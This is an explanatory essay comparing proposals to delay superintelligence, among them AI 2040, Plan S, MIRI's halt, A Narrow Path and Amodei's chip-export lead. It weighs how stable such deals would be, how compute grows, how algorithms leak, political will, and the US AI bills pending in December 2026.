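The other accumulating dangers on Alexander's list include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling fertility and worsening politics. He expects a longer delay to lower the risk from AI and raise these other risks, with the two becoming equal after decades rather than centuries. In the earlier calculation that gave a best wait of 51 years, raising the state risk from 0.2% to 1% a year shortens the wait to 18 years. One commenter expects the opposite trend, arguing that if the great powers of 2126 got along as well as France and Germany do now, a century's delay would make the world a safer place to build AI.

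Unless governments slow it, the spread of cheap computing sets the shortest limit on how long superintelligence can be postponed. If they do slow it, the deal itself becomes the limit, because it would probably collapse after around ten years. AI 2040 fits within that period but leaves little room for alignment to take twice as long as hoped.

### A collapse after years of building

The danger if the plan collapses also grows with time. AI 2040 proposes holding back software while still building data centres, on the theory that larger models are easier to make safe than cleverer ones. Davidson calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By his estimate, this growth would shorten an intelligence explosion from a year in 2030 to about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

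One proposed deal between America and China would make their new computing power easy to destroy. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within reach of the other's forces. If the deal ended, both countries would lose these data centres and return to roughly the computing power they had before.

Davidson doubts that they would go through with it. If China caught America cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, and much of an economy that by then depended on them. It would also fall further behind, since its share of the surviving computing power would be smaller. A president who hesitated for a few days could be too late. Friedman has the opposite worry, that a rival would be tempted to strike such exposed and valuable sites first, or to react to a false alarm.

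Davidson would rather freeze chip production at first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later if that proved safer, but would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. This is a strong argument for an agreement that may last only ten years. Davidson thinks the main drawback is that improving AI through software is probably less safe than building larger models, whose written reasoning people can follow. Software advances are also more likely to leak to hidden projects.

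### Longer and shorter delays

Other plans ask for anything from a year to a century.

| Plan | Length of the delay | What the time is for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040 | About 10 years from the deal | Alignment research by expert-level AI | Very high confidence in alignment |
| Plan S | A halt of at least 3–5 years, then slower progress than in AI 2040 | Planning a safe way forward | Broad agreement that the plan is safe |
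| Limits on chip supply | 15–30 years, by one commenter's guess | More research at a slower pace | Better algorithms eventually make up for scarce chips |
| MIRI's international halt | No set length | Waiting until people can develop AI without the risk of extinction | Development becoming safe |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | New institutions, then a science of safe AI | Stable institutions and enough scientific understanding |
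| Amodei's lead | A year or two | More careful work by the leading democracies | Rivals catching up |

Plan S, for "Shut It All Down", is the longer alternative within the scenario. Under this plan, nobody trains more capable AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. AI 2040 instead requires officials to judge one new system after another, and a single bad judgement could be catastrophic. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, the authors recommend Plan S to anyone who thinks that a deal would be stable and that more capable AI would not help much with safety. They expect that the plan would plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

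Lifland's case for AI 2040 rests on what people would have if the deal failed early. After three years of AI 2040, increasingly capable systems would have done a lot of useful safety research, while Plan S would have produced much less in the same time. Even if the deal were very unlikely to collapse, Lifland thinks people should build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of the other risks. Some critics reply that current AI is poor at the kind of research alignment needs, in which case the more capable systems would add danger without saving time.

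Plan S can also make things worse if chip factories keep expanding during the halt, since development would restart with far more computing power. Several commenters therefore wanted to restrict the factories. One thought heavy limits on chip supply could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years even if algorithm research continued, but gave no calculation. Another proposed destroying the factories and their equipment, and estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years.

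China's experience supports the lower end of that estimate. Since roughly 2019, it has been trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns. According to Reuters reports that a commenter cited, engineers finished a prototype in 2025 and the government wants working chips by 2028. That would take about nine years, even with state money and the help of former employees of the only company that makes such machines. The AI Futures Project thought that dismantling the chip factories was plausibly as good as its own plan or better. Its main worry was that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world that had given up the rest.

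The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants a halt with no end date. In 2025 its researchers drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if it started now, but concede that the political will does not exist. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that AI 2040 would work as written. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks it might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

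Some supporters of a long halt want to use it to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation can decide what to build. The halt would then have to last at least as long as that takes. One of AI 2040's authors replied that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population was almost impossible in less than thirty years, and that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster.

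*A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2024) begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It then proposes international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing those measures. Once both are in place, scientists would work towards powerful AI that stays under human control. The 20 years allow time for slow institutional work, but if agreements collapse at the rate *AI 2040* implies, one would have only a 27% chance of lasting that long.

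In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for gaining only a year or two. He considers a general halt unrealistic because other companies and countries would carry on. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. This plan doesn't depend on an agreement with China that could lapse. But the lead shrinks as China builds its own chips, and American companies all have to slow down together, or the fastest one will use up the lead. In Gan's model, even twelve months greatly reduces the risk, provided the companies spend them on safety research.

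### Algorithms that spread without data centres

AI 2040 controls chips much more tightly than ideas. It requires companies to publish their research methods, although they keep the trained models private. A commenter on the announcement objected that somebody could discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that everyone would then have it. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, like those that already exist for spreading nuclear weapons secrets.

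The authors replied that their plan does slow progress on algorithms. Companies have less reason to invest in a discovery if competitors can copy it at once, and regulators can ban methods that look dangerous. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's AI was safe. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there were the political will for them and ways to reduce the harm to free speech.

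The incentive is probably weaker than the plan needs. Romeo Dean, another co-author, conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation rather than transparency. A critic of the plan expected the bureaucracy to slow progress by a factor of two at most. In the million-chip example, at the lower rate of improvement, halving the speed of software progress extends the window from 7.5 years to 10, which would help but falls well short of decades. Davidson adds that methods published and then banned would accumulate, and any government that left the deal could use them immediately.

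Secrecy has a similar weakness. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm it produced, and either could run it without the other knowing. Neither approach can protect an agreement for long once dangerous AI no longer needs a large data centre.

### If superintelligence is far away

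Many critics reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon. *A short summary of AI 2040*, which is otherwise enthusiastic, regrets that the plan includes little about what would happen if progress were slower than its authors expect. Mowshowitz, who does expect superintelligence soon, agrees that such a disruptive plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

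Alexander replies that if AI is on course for only a few interesting innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". That is too dismissive, because the plan's early steps have drawbacks even if the danger never comes. A limit at the level of top experts has no effect while AI remains far below it, but the plan begins by stopping all new training runs and then moves data centres to places where a rival can destroy them.

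Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on alarming events, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and take one much more seriously if enough of those events happened. Both sides could accept this because each expected events to prove it right. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

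Unemployment would also be a poor warning sign. As Kokotajlo points out, AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while most people still have jobs. A measure of how far AI has automated AI research would give earlier warning, although the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration shows how hard it is to agree on such a measure.

### Political will

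The plan's authors think it will probably not happen. Friedman reports that individual authors gave it a 3–15% chance, while 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for the plan or something like it. Kokotajlo has already revised his figure, according to Lawfare. Multiplying the 80,000 Hours range by the 52% chance that a deal stays intact for ten years gives a 3–10% chance of a ten-year delay. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

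Friedman thinks a shared danger is not enough to produce a deal. To attract China, the plan gives it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. But Beijing would see an agreement that preserved America's lead as containment. The plan also needs an American president who can quickly direct private companies and a Chinese government that opens its research to inspectors, and neither political system is good at its part.

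Alexander argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. When a reader asked why China's leaders would accept less power at home, the AI Futures Project replied that they could lose all of it if China lost the race. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. Mowshowitz cites the Covid lockdowns as proof that governments can quickly do things that seemed impossible a few months earlier.

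These examples show that a crisis can create political will, but both crises were already visible to everyone. AI 2040 depends on governments acting before the worst has happened and then cooperating for ten years, whereas the wartime alliance broke up soon after Germany's defeat. Kokotajlo has since changed the order of his plan and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

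### Proposals before governments in December 2026

No government had proposed postponing superintelligence to a particular date. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

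The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to AI 2040's limit on capability. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It covers only one country and sets no level at which development must stop, but it would create a restriction that the United States could ask China to match.

President Trump's position makes early action unlikely. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight,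 independent checks and disclosure of risks. The compact would not itself be a slowdown, but it could start the diplomacy that a slowdown needs.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if the draft became law on January 1, 2027, they would not start until July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.
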